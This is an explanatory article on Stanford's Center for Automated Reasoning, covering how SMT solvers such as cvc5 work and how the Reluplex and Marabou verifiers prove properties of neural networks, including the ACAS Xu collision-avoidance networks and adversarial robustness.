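# The Stanford Center for Automated Reasoning (Centaur) and neural network verification

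## What is Centaur, and how do its SMT solvers work?

The Stanford Center for Automated Reasoning (Centaur) is a Stanford University research center whose members build programs that automatically prove or refute logical statements. They use these programs to check software, computer chips and neural networks. Centaur's mission ranges from developing new theory and algorithms to building tools that solve real-world problems. Much of the work is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. The proof holds for every input the specification covers, whereas testing checks only the inputs somebody tried.

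Clark Barrett has directed the center since 2021. He earned his PhD at Stanford in 2003. According to Stanford University's *Clark Barrett*, his dissertation introduced satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), the technique behind most of Centaur's tools. Another Stanford biography calls him "an early pioneer" of SMT, which is the safer description because several groups developed the field in parallel. At the company 0-In Design Automation, he helped build one of the first commercially successful tool-sets of its kind for checking hardware designs. He also taught at New York University before returning to Stanford in 2016. The Computer Aided Verification conference (CAV) gave him its award in 2021 for contributions to SMT and in 2024 for applying formal methods to neural networks.

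Companies fund part of Centaur's research through an affiliates program, which began in 2022 with Amazon, AdaCore, Certora and VMware as founding sponsors. Centaur's *Platinum Members* lists annual fees of $100,000 for Gold members and $200,000 for Platinum members. Members can pose research problems, recruit students and get priority for bug fixes and new features. The center shares the program's results with the public, and the researchers intend to release all their software under permissive open-source licenses. Centaur's *Additional affiliates and sponsors* notes that government grants and gifts supplement the fees. Amazon has the closest ties to the center, since it sponsors the center, uses its solver and has employed Barrett as an Amazon Scholar since 2023.

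Since 2019 Barrett has also co-directed the Stanford Center for AI Safety, a separate body with its own affiliates program. It aims to develop rigorous techniques for building safe and trustworthy AI systems, and its faculty has included specialists in reinforcement learning and in law. Centaur specializes in automated reasoning, but applies it to AI systems and anything else a formula can describe. The two centers overlap in neural network verification.

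### How an SMT solver works

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of values makes a logical formula true, where the formula may involve numbers, arrays, strings and the like. An SMT solver is a program that returns SAT if such an assignment exists and UNSAT if none does.

Take two unknown numbers, x and y, and four requirements:

- x ≥ 3
- y ≥ 0
- y ≤ 3
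- x + y ≤ 2 or y ≥ 4

The solver divides the labor. One component, the SAT engine, deals only with "and", "or" and "not", and treats each inequality as an opaque letter. Write A for x ≥ 3, B for y ≥ 0, C for y ≤ 3, D for x + y ≤ 2 and E for y ≥ 4, and the formula becomes "A and B and C and (D or E)". The other component is a theory solver, which reasons about one domain, in this case linear arithmetic. It takes a plain list of inequalities and determines whether they can all hold at once. The two then alternate:

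1. The SAT engine has to make A, B and C true. It also needs D or E, and tries D.
2. The theory solver checks the choice. Since x ≥ 3 and y ≥ 0, the sum x + y is at least 3, which contradicts x + y ≤ 2. It returns a conflict: A, B and D cannot all be true.
3. The SAT engine adds that conflict to the formula as a new rule. A and B are fixed, so D must be false, and E must therefore be true.
4. The theory solver checks again. Now y ≥ 4 contradicts y ≤ 3, so C and E cannot both be true.
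5. With both rules in place, no way of making the letters true or false satisfies the formula. The answer is UNSAT.

If the third requirement had been y ≤ 5, step 4 would have produced no conflict, and the solver would have returned SAT with a solution such as x = 3, y = 4.

Step 2 is obvious to a human reader, but the theory solver needs a procedure for it. Barrett, de Moura and Fontaine, in *Proofs in Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, describe the usual one, an adaptation of the simplex algorithm from optimization. It first gives the sum a name, s = x + y, so that every inequality becomes a bound on a single variable. Then it keeps a trial assignment that satisfies the equation, and tries to repair the violated bounds one at a time. Start with x = 3 and y = 0. The equation makes s equal to 3, above its limit of 2. Lowering s means lowering x or y, and both already sit at their minimum. No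 repair is possible, and the three bounds that block it are the conflict. (Reluplex, the network verifier of 2017, is a modification of this algorithm.)

The conflict in step 2 leaves out C, which had nothing to do with the contradiction. Leaving out irrelevant assumptions turned out to be decisive. Barrett and his co-authors recall that their first attempts to attach a SAT engine to their solver went badly because the theory component reported that a combination was impossible but not why. The SAT engine could then rule out little more than the exact combination it had just tried, and it often failed to finish even on fairly easy problems. A conversation with Cormac Flanagan, who was building his own solver, led to the fix. Barrett's solver already recorded proofs, and the proof of a contradiction mentions only the assumptions that produced it, so those assumptions could serve as the conflict.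 Nearly every modern SMT solver uses the architecture that grew out of this idea.

### From SVC to cvc5

The solver in that story was the Cooperating Validity Checker (CVC), which Barrett and Aaron Stump built at Stanford under the supervision of David Dill. It replaced the Stanford Validity Checker (SVC), which Dill's group had been using for its verification work. *A Versatile and Industrial-Strength SMT Solver* (Barbosa, Barrett and colleagues) dates SVC to 1996 and CVC to 2002, followed by CVC Lite in 2003, CVC3 in 2007, CVC4 in 2012 and cvc5 in 2022. Although the later solvers kept the CVC name, CVC4 was a rewrite from scratch, and cvc5 contains no code older than CVC4.

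The project moved with Barrett from New York University to Stanford. When Deters announced a new version in *CVC4 1.3 Released* (2013), the developers were at New York University and the University of Iowa, where Barrett's long-standing collaborator Cesare Tinelli is a professor. The 2022 paper that introduced the current solver had sixteen authors, including ten with a Stanford affiliation and four at Iowa.

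In *cvc5*, Barbosa, Barrett and colleagues compared the solver with its predecessor and with Z3, a widely used solver from Microsoft Research. Each solver was given 379,750 problems, with one processor core and 20 minutes for each problem.

| Solver | Problems solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| cvc5 | 346,638 | 91.3% |
| CVC4 | 342,559 | 90.2% |
| Z3 | 340,819 | 89.7% |

The three solvers never gave conflicting answers. cvc5's lead is small and uneven, though. Two categories of problems with quantifiers ("for all", "there exists") account for 3,736 of the 5,819 problems by which cvc5 beat Z3. On linear arithmetic over the real numbers without quantifiers, cvc5 solved 1,849 of 2,008 problems, fewer than Z3 (1,864) and CVC4 (1,881). Questions about neural networks produce this kind of arithmetic. The cvc5 team ran the comparison itself, using options from its own competition scripts for cvc5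 and CVC4, and it describes no such tuning for Z3.

Users need a solver to be correct as well as fast. Anyone can check a SAT answer by substituting its values into the formula, but accepting an UNSAT answer means trusting a large program, and large programs have bugs. A 2007 competition exposed a bug in CVC3. By running the solver's proofs through an independent checker, the developers quickly traced the bug to a faulty rule that had been in the code for years. cvc5 has had bugs too, and *Once4All* (2025), a paper on finding solver bugs with machine-generated formulas, uses one as its motivating example.

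So cvc5 can print a proof of an UNSAT answer for a separate program to check. For the formula above, the arithmetic in such a proof is just addition. Adding 3 ≤ x, 0 ≤ y and x + y ≤ 2, then cancelling x + y on both sides, leaves 3 ≤ 2, or 1 ≤ 0. Farkas' lemma guarantees that every contradictory set of linear inequalities adds up to 1 ≤ 0 once each inequality is multiplied by the right number. The rest of the proof combines the learned rules until they produce a contradiction. Barbosa and colleagues aimed to make checking a proof inherently simpler than finding it. The solver writes proofs in three formats, LFSC, Alethe and Lean 4. The last two connect it to proof assistants, which check mathematical arguments step by step against a small core of rules. In 2022, Lean proofs worked for only some of the solver's theories. Work on them continues, and the program of Centaur's 2026 meeting included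 progress reports on Lean and Isabelle, another proof assistant.

The solver is still under active development. It has reached at least version 1.3.0, which OCaml's cvc5 package supports, and the program of the 2026 SMT Workshop included an extension by Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues for reasoning about cycles in relations. The solver's best-documented industrial user is Amazon, whose tool Zelkova analyzes the access policies of Amazon Web Services, the rules for who may do what with a customer's data and machines in the cloud. In 2022 Zelkova ran on CVC4, and CVC4's users were moving to cvc5.

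### The common language and the yearly contest

A comparison across 379,750 problems is possible only because rival solvers read the same language. That language is part of SMT-LIB, an international initiative that dates from 2003. In it, the worked formula looks like this:

```
(set-logic QF_LRA)
(declare-fun x () Real)
(declare-fun y () Real)
(assert (>= x 3))
(assert (>= y 0))
(assert (<= y 3))
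(assert (or (<= (+ x y) 2) (>= y 4)))
(check-sat)
```

The first line names the logic (quantifier-free linear real arithmetic), the next two declare the unknowns, each "assert" adds a requirement, and the last line makes the solver check whether all the requirements can be met together. Any solver that supports this logic should return "unsat". The latest version of the standard, 2.7, came out in February 2025, according to SMT-LIB. SMT-LIB also collects problems. In *Exploring the SMT-LIB Benchmark Library*, Schurr, Bobot and colleagues (2026) count 495,180 in the 2025 release, most of them from real applications.

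The annual competition, SMT-COMP, has used this library since 2005. Under the rules in *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)* (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, 2026), solvers enter divisions by type of problem, and the number of problems solved decides the winner. The 2025 contest took almost ten years of processor time. cvc5 won that year's division combining quantifiers and equality with non-linear arithmetic, solving 6,722 of 10,232 problems, while the runner-up scored 3,992 (SMT-COMP, *Equality_NonLinearArith (Single Query Track)*, 2025). It narrowly lost a quantifier-free division with linear arithmetic, 1,795 to 1,798 (SMT-COMP, *QF_Equality_LinearArith (Single Query Track)*, 2025). A variant of Bitwuzla, a more specialized solver, won on formulas about fixed-width binary numbers (SMT-COMP, 2025). Consistent with the 2022 comparison, cvc5 is a generalist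 that is strongest on formulas that mix several theories with quantifiers.

Barrett is one of the current maintainers of the problem library and contributed to earlier versions of the competition rules, and his team enters cvc5. These roles could appear to conflict, but researchers at other universities run the contest, and they scramble the problems so that no solver can recognize one by its wording. For 2026 they also drew the problems from the previous year's library, so that all entrants had the same chance to see them.

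### Chips and zero-knowledge circuits

Much of the center's other work puts an SMT solver inside a larger tool. Pono is a model checker, a program that determines whether a system that changes step by step, such as a digital circuit, can ever reach a bad state. With Subhasish Mitra, a Stanford hardware specialist, Barrett developed Symbolic QED (for "quick error detection"), on which Stanford and New York University hold a patent. It has a processor carry out each instruction twice on separate registers, and a model checker searches for any short program on which the two results differ. Engineers do not have to write a detailed specification of the chip, because the check only requires the two results to match. A-QED applies a similar consistency check to accelerators, chips that specialize in one kind of computation. Newer work concerns finite fields, number systems in which arithmetic wraps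 around at a prime. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else, use circuits over such fields, and a mistake in a circuit can let someone prove a false statement. Alex Ozdemir, then a doctoral student of Barrett's, described on cvc5's *Blog* in January 2024 how he added finite fields to the solver.

### From a neural network to a verification query

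A neural network passes numbers through layers of nodes to produce other numbers. Each hidden node multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds up the results. In many networks, it then applies the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. A ReLU is active when its input is at least 0 and inactive when its input is at most 0.

For example, a toy network might have two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1. It has two hidden nodes, h₁ = max(0, a − b) and h₂ = max(0, b − a), and its output is h₁ + h₂. The property to verify is that the output never exceeds 1. Testing cannot prove this, because there are infinitely many inputs, so the solver searches for a violation instead. The verification query combines the network, written as a set of equations, with the negation of the property, here "the output is greater than 1". If the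 solver returns UNSAT, no input violates the property, so it holds. If it returns SAT, the values it found for a and b are a counterexample, an input on which the property fails.

ReLU is not linear, but it can be written as an "or" of two linear cases. The statement h = max(0, z) means "z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z ≤ 0 and h = 0". The solver can therefore handle the query the same way as the formula with x and y, with each case split assuming that one ReLU is active or inactive. If h₁ is active and h₂ is inactive, the output is a − b, which cannot exceed 1. If h₂ is active and h₁ is inactive, the output is b − a, which cannot exceed 1 either. If both are active, then a = b and the output is 0. If both are inactive, the output is also 0. Every case contradicts "greater than 1", so the answer is UNSAT and the property holds. If the specification had required an output of at most 0.5, the solver would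 have returned SAT with a counterexample such as a = 1, b = 0.

A verifier is sound if its answers are never wrong, and complete if it would settle every query given enough time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound. An SMT solver for linear arithmetic has both properties, bugs aside, so in principle it is enough to verify a network of ReLUs. But it could take far too long, because the number of cases to check can double with each ReLU. Two ReLUs gave four cases, n give 2ⁿ, and 300 give about 10⁹⁰. Barrett and colleagues designed Reluplex to settle queries without splitting on most of the ReLUs.

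## How did Reluplex prove properties of a neural network?

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) first tested how existing solvers handle so many cases. They wrote eight simple queries about two networks with 300 ReLUs each. For each query, a solver had four hours to find an input that raises one output to at least a given value. Such an input always existed.

| Solver | Queries solved | Time for each solved query |
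|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 of 8 | – |
| Z3 | 0 of 8 | – |
| Yices | 2 of 8 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSat | 2 of 8 | 2,040 and 9,780 seconds |
| Gurobi | 3 of 8 | 1 second |
| Reluplex | 8 of 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |

The first four are general SMT solvers. Katz and colleagues attributed their poor results to the lack of built-in support for ReLUs and the use of exact fractions, which are much slower to compute with than the rounded floating-point numbers in Reluplex. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the new algorithm. The comparison with Gurobi, a commercial optimizer, is more informative because Gurobi also uses floating-point arithmetic. It finished almost at once when it could avoid a case split, but otherwise ran out of time. Since all eight queries had a solution, the test measured only how quickly the programs find one, not how quickly they prove that none exists,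 which is usually harder.

### Repair first, split last

Reluplex, short for "ReLU with simplex", extends the simplex procedure, which repairs violated bounds but cannot express a ReLU. Reluplex therefore stores each ReLU as a pair of variables, b for its input and f for its output. Linear equations connect b to the previous layer and f to the next one. Reluplex keeps the requirement that f = max(0, b) on a separate list, and the trial assignment may temporarily violate it, just as it may violate a bound.

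The search runs as follows:

1. Repair any variable that is outside its bounds, using the ordinary simplex moves. Some variables are free to change, while the equations fix the values of the others. To change a fixed one, the algorithm first swaps its role with that of a free variable in the same equation, which is called a pivot.
2. When all the bounds hold, pick a broken pair, one in which f differs from max(0, b). Change one of the two to match the other. This may push other variables out of bounds, in which case go back to step 1.
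3. If the same pair has already needed five repairs, split on it. One case assumes b ≥ 0 and the other assumes b ≤ 0.
4. Answer SAT as soon as all bounds and all pairs hold. Answer UNSAT if every case ends in a contradiction.

The limit of five came from experiment. Without some limit, the algorithm could keep repairing the same pairs forever. At worst, it splits on every ReLU and solves an ordinary simplex problem for each resulting case, so with exact arithmetic it is sound and complete.

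Katz and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has one input x, two ReLUs and one output y:

- b₁ = x
- b₂ = −x
- y = f₁ + f₂

The query is whether x can lie in [0, 1] while y lies in [0.5, 1]. All variables start at 0. Each equation has an extra variable equal to the difference between its two sides. This variable must be 0, so a mismatch between the sides counts as a violated bound.

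| Change | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y ≠ f₁ + f₂ |
| Raise f₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ ≠ max(0, b₁) |
| Raise b₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₁ ≠ x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₂ ≠ −x |
| Lower b₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

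The answer is SAT, with x = 0.5 and y = 0.5, and the algorithm never had to split. (The paper says that this network's output always equals its input. By its own equations the output is max(0, x) + max(0, −x), the absolute value of x, which equals x only when x is not negative. The slip doesn't affect the example, since the query allows only inputs from 0 to 1.)

A query with no solution shows when Reluplex splits. If the input range is widened to [−1, 1] and the output must be at least 1.5, the answer should be UNSAT, because the absolute value of x never exceeds 1. But f₁ and f₂ can each reach 1 separately, so their bounds allow a sum of up to 2. Reluplex repairs pairs until one of them, say the first, reaches the repair limit, and then splits on that pair. If the first ReLU is active, x is at least 0, so b₂ is at most 0, the second ReLU is inactive, and y = f₁ ≤ 1. If the first ReLU is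 inactive, f₁ = 0 and y = f₂ ≤ 1. Both cases contradict y ≥ 1.5.

One split was enough for two ReLUs because the new bound on x decided the second one. Throughout the search, Reluplex uses the equations to derive tighter bounds for each variable from the bounds of the others, and whenever b can have only one sign, it fixes that ReLU for good. On the aircraft networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs eliminated the rest. If a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound, the current case is impossible, and the algorithm traces which split caused this. If it was the fifth of eight nested splits, the algorithm can undo the eighth, seventh and sixth immediately instead of exploring their other halves.

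### The collision-avoidance networks

The networks came from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that issues turning advisories. Its developers had been using a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about the memory available on certified aircraft hardware. 45 networks could replace the table and take up less than 3 MB. Each network covers one combination of five previous advisories and nine values for the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation, and has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. The five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

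Earlier certification work had simulated 1.5 million encounters, but simulation could miss a bad advisory between the tested points. Before Reluplex, dedicated verification tools had handled only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the ACAS Xu networks.

| Property | Requirement | Result | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
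| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: "clear" scores at most 1,500 | Proved on 41 networks, 4 timeouts | 394,517 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | Proved on 1, failed on 35 | 82,882 |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear" | Proved on 42 | 28,156 |
| 4 | Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly: not "clear" | Proved on 42 | 12,475 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved on 1 | 19,355 |
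| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | Proved on 1 | 180,288 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | Timeout on 1 | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | Failed on 1 | 40,102 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | Proved on 1 | 99,634 |
| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear" | Proved on 1 | 19,944 |

The proofs for property 1 took about 110 hours in total, or 2.7 hours per network. That is slow, but checking 2³⁰⁰ cases one by one would have been hopeless. The deepest search, on property 8, nested splits only 69 levels deep.

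The size of the input region greatly affects how hard a property is to verify. Property 3 covers only intruders that are 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, with tight limits on the intruder's heading and both aircraft's speeds. Property 7 covers every distance up to 60,760 feet and every angle. Its verification timed out, which Katz and colleagues attribute to the large input region and the particular network.

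Property 8 failed because Reluplex found an input on which the network's output differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already shown the discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Property 2 failed on 35 networks, but the researchers decided that the behavior was acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may keep advising one even when the intruder is far away. A counterexample proves that a network and its specification don't match, but people still have to decide which is wrong. The proofs cover only the advisories, so showing that an aircraft that follows them avoids a collision requires a further analysis of how the aircraft move, which Katz and colleagues left to later work.

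They also tested local robustness, the property that no input within a set distance δ of a given input changes the network's decision. Distance here means the largest change to any single input value. For the first of five arbitrarily chosen points, the results were:

| δ | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | SAT | SAT | SAT | UNSAT | UNSAT |
| Seconds | 135 | 239 | 24 | 609 | 57 |

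The network is therefore robust at this point up to a distance of at least 0.025, but at least one input within 0.05 of the point produces a different advisory. This result applies only to inputs near that point. Proving global robustness, which covers all inputs, requires two copies of the network in a single query, which doubles the number of ReLUs. Katz and colleagues could prove it only for small networks.

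Rounding errors could have made any of these proofs wrong. A query on a large network can take millions of pivots, and exact fractions would have made each one at least ten times slower, so the program used floating-point numbers, whose rounding errors can add up. Every 5,000 pivots, it measured the accumulated error and, if this exceeded one millionth, rebuilt its equations from the original ones. Most experiments needed at most two such repairs. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this safeguard makes a wrong answer less likely but "does not guarantee soundness". The program that produced the ACAS Xu results might therefore be unsound, even though the algorithm is sound. They suggested replaying solutions in exact arithmetic, or producing proofs that a separate program could check.

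### The NP-completeness proof and its flaw

The Reluplex paper argues that a better algorithm is unlikely to avoid the exponential worst case, because verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that the problem is both in NP and NP-hard. It is in NP because every SAT answer has short evidence that a program can check in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the query's size). It is NP-hard because every other problem in NP can be translated into it efficiently.

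For the second half it is enough to translate one problem already known to be NP-complete. Katz and colleagues chose 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r". Their translation gives the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and builds the logic from small pieces of network called gadgets:

- "not p" becomes 1 − p.
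- "p or q or r" becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − (p + q + r)), which is 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 if all are 0.
- "and" becomes a sum over all the clauses, which must equal the number of clauses.

This works as long as every input is 0 or 1. But linear constraints can only confine an input to an interval, so an input could also be 0.3. The proof therefore adds another gadget to each input x, which computes max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for some very small ε. The proof requires the output to lie between 0 and ε, which was supposed to force x to be within ε of 0 or 1.

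Sälzer and Lange (2021) pointed out in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* that the gadget doesn't exclude values between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5, both terms are max(0, −0.4), so the gadget outputs 0 and accepts the input. It accepts every other value from 0 to 1 as well. Setting every variable to 0.5 therefore satisfies every clause, because each variable and each negation has the value 0.5, the three in a clause add up to 1.5, and the "or" gadget outputs 1. The translated query would be SAT for every formula, including contradictory ones.

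Sälzer and Lange replaced the gadget with max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½ and required it to output exactly 0. This expression is the distance from x to ½, minus ½, so it is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. At x = 0.5 it is −0.5, so that input does not satisfy the query. Katz and colleagues also repaired their gadget, slightly differently, in a longer version of their paper.

The first half of the proof also had a gap. It used the satisfying input as the evidence, but a real number can take arbitrarily many digits to write down, and the proof didn't show that a short satisfying input always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLUs are active and which are inactive. Once the list is fixed, only linear inequalities remain, and known algorithms solve those in polynomial time. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), an expanded version of their paper, also supplies the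 missing bound on the input's size.

The theorem was never in serious doubt, and the repaired version is stronger. Verification is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (zero, one positive number and one negative number). It takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit. The difficulty therefore comes from ReLUs that could be either active or inactive, which is why bound tightening helps so much.

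Because verification is NP-complete, no algorithm can settle every query in polynomial time unless P = NP, which remains an open question. Until October 2026, it also seemed reasonable to conclude that verification takes exponential time in the worst case. That conclusion relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some constant c > 0. Sälzer and Lange's one-layer construction turns a formula with n variables and m clauses into a network with only 2n + m ReLUs, so the lower bound would have carried over to verification. OpenAI's refutation of the hypothesis removes that argument.

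The new algorithm does not provide a faster verifier. Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that statements which relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis have lost their support but may still be true. The algorithm also offers no improvement for problems such as Traveling Salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. A network query, with all its arithmetic on real numbers, probably has the same difficulty. Even for 3-SAT, the speed-up is purely theoretical. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

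### Measuring attacks and defenses exactly

Reluplex also helped researchers evaluate defenses against adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a network misclassifies them. Researchers had proposed many defenses, but new attacks kept breaking them. Experiments alone could not show that a defense worked, because one that withstood every known attack might still fail against a new one. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues, including Barrett and Dill, used Reluplex to find the closest adversarial example to a given input, so that no attack could find a closer one.

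Each search started from an adversarial example that a standard attack had found. Its distance from the original image set an upper limit on the distance to the closest adversarial example. Reluplex then determined whether one existed within a smaller distance. A SAT answer lowered the upper limit and an UNSAT answer raised the lower one, and the search stopped when the two were within 0.001 of each other. The network classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with 97% accuracy and had fewer than 100 hidden nodes. There were 90 searches, one for each of nine wrong labels on ten images.

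On the ordinary network, 38 of the 90 searches finished. In these, the attack's examples were on average 0.042 away from the original image, on a scale where each pixel runs from 0 to 1, and the closest possible examples were 0.038 away. Averaged over the individual searches, the closest possible example was about 12% closer than the attack's. The attack was therefore generally close to optimal, but in many instances it got stuck in a local minimum, and the closest possible example was 30% or 40% closer.

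They tested adversarial training, a defense that retrains a network on adversarial examples. On the retrained network, 81 of the 90 searches finished. For the 35 searches that finished on both networks, the average distance to the closest adversarial example rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. But in 7 of the 35, the retrained network was easier to fool than the original, by an average of 12.8%.

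This is much stronger evidence for a defense than surviving a list of attacks, since no future attack can get closer on those images. But it covers only two small networks and the searches that finished, and the 55 left out of the comparison may not resemble the 35 in it. The reservation about floating-point arithmetic also applies to these proofs, because Carlini and colleagues used the same prototype program. They could not explain why the retrained network was so much easier to verify. They suspected that fewer of its ReLUs switched between active and inactive, but found no significant difference.

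Only 6 of the 90 searches on the ordinary network finished when distance was measured as the sum of all pixel changes instead of the largest one. Reluplex can express the absolute value of a change x as ReLU(2x) − x, but this adds one ReLU for each of the image's 784 pixels, several times as many as the network contains. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review of the field, calls the method the "ground truth attack" and describes it as the first serious calculation of a classifier's exact robustness. According to the review, newer methods had already made the calculation more efficient by then.

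## What did Marabou add, and how far do network verifiers reach now?

In 2019 Guy Katz, Barrett and colleagues replaced Reluplex, a prototype, with Marabou, a verifier they wrote from scratch. Katz, the first author of the Reluplex paper, leads a group at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem that develops Marabou jointly with Barrett's group at Stanford. The first version searched much as Reluplex did, by repairing broken ReLU pairs and splitting on those that kept breaking. It supported only ReLUs and the maximum function, and it made little use of a network's layered structure. Later versions use that structure through bound propagation, which computes limits on every node's value, layer by layer.

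### Bound propagation and branch and bound

The simplest kind of bound propagation gives each node an interval. In the two-ReLU network from the Reluplex paper, with output y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) and an input x between −1 and 1, each ReLU outputs a value in [0, 1], so y lies in [0, 2]. This doesn't prove that y is at most 1.5, but a single split at x = 0 narrows the interval for y to [0, 1] in each half, which proves it. On larger networks, branch and bound computes bounds, splits every case that the bounds leave open, and repeats until it settles every case or finds a counterexample.

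Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. Linear bound propagation, developed as DeepPoly and CROWN, expresses bounds in terms of the input instead of as plain numbers. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2. The first ReLU's output is therefore at most (x + 1)/2, and the second's is at most (−x + 1)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1. In deeper networks, the gaps between the lines and the true functions add up, so verifiers still have to split.

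### What changed in Marabou 2.0

*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes seven kinds of bound propagation, of which the linear kind is the default. Marabou runs bound propagation on every new case and uses the tighter bounds in the search.

Marabou's developers also replaced Reluplex's repairs with a procedure called DeepSoI. It adds up how far each ReLU pair is from satisfying f = max(0, b), then tries to reduce the total, partly by random moves. A total of zero means it has found a solution. When Marabou has to split, it chooses the ReLU with the largest estimated effect on the total.

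Marabou 2.0 supports more than ten kinds of non-linear function. Some, such as the sigmoid, are smooth curves that no finite number of linear pieces can reproduce exactly. Marabou approximates these with straight lines and adds more lines if a proposed solution doesn't lie on the curve. It can also divide a query among several processors. By default, it splits the input ranges when there are ten inputs or fewer, and splits on ReLUs when there are more. Alternatively, each processor can attempt the whole query with a different random seed.

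Wu and colleagues compared an early version of Marabou with the new one on 745 queries from four applications, allowing one processor core and one hour for each query. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 of them and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory use fell from 604 MB to 57 MB. Neither parallel solving nor an external optimizer contributed to these gains. Part of the gains came from changing case splits so that they only change the bounds of existing variables instead of adding equations. This cut the running time of the simplex engine by more than half.

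### Proofs that another program can check

In 2022, Omri Isac, Barrett, Min Zhang and Katz extended Marabou to produce proofs, which the Reluplex paper had suggested as a remedy for rounding errors. As in cvc5's proofs for linear arithmetic, contradictory inequalities are added together to give an impossible one. A proof about a network needs one such sum for every case in which the search ended. For the two-ReLU network and the query "y is at least 1.5", the proof needs two sums. When x ≥ 0, the ReLU outputs satisfy f₁ ≤ 1 and f₂ ≤ 0, and adding these to 1.5 ≤ f₁ + f₂ gives 1.5 ≤ 1. When x ≤ 0, the bounds on f₁ and f₂ are swapped, and the sum gives the same contradiction.

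The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility, that each derived bound such as f₂ ≤ 0 is justified, and that the sums are correct.

Marabou produced proof certificates for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu queries, with overhead that Wu and colleagues call mild. Some of the other 67 queries probably had counterexamples, which need no certificate. The certificates contained over 1.46 million final cases. Marabou's own checker confirmed more than 99.99% of these cases, and a trusted SMT solver confirmed the rest.

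Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) point to two larger drawbacks in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*. Proofs can take up a lot of memory, and the verifier has to switch off every optimization that the proof format doesn't cover. In Marabou 2.0 this included parallel solving. Another such optimization is abstraction, which replaces the network with a smaller one whose range of outputs includes everything the original can produce. For example, to prove that the two-ReLU network's output is at most 2.5, the verifier can replace both ReLUs with the interval [0, 2]. This is too coarse to prove a limit of 1.5, so the verifier has to restore some of the detail.

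Elboher and colleagues propose a two-part proof that the small network has the property and that its outputs cover those of the original. This should also make proofs shorter. They present the method as work in progress and leave its evaluation for later, so how much it helps is still unknown.

### Applications

Local robustness lets every pixel of an image change independently, but real changes, such as different weather, affect many pixels in a coordinated way. Haoze Wu, Barrett and colleagues therefore connected two networks. The first, a generative model, takes an image and a few numbers that describe a change, and outputs the changed image, which the second network classifies. The verifier then checks whether any setting of those numbers, within a given distance of the average change, leads to a wrong classification.

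The Marabou team turned one version, in which the generator slants handwritten digits, into a benchmark for the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that six verifiers settled all 72 queries, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples. A proof covers only the images the generator can produce, so the classifier may still fail on real slanted digits if the generator renders them poorly.

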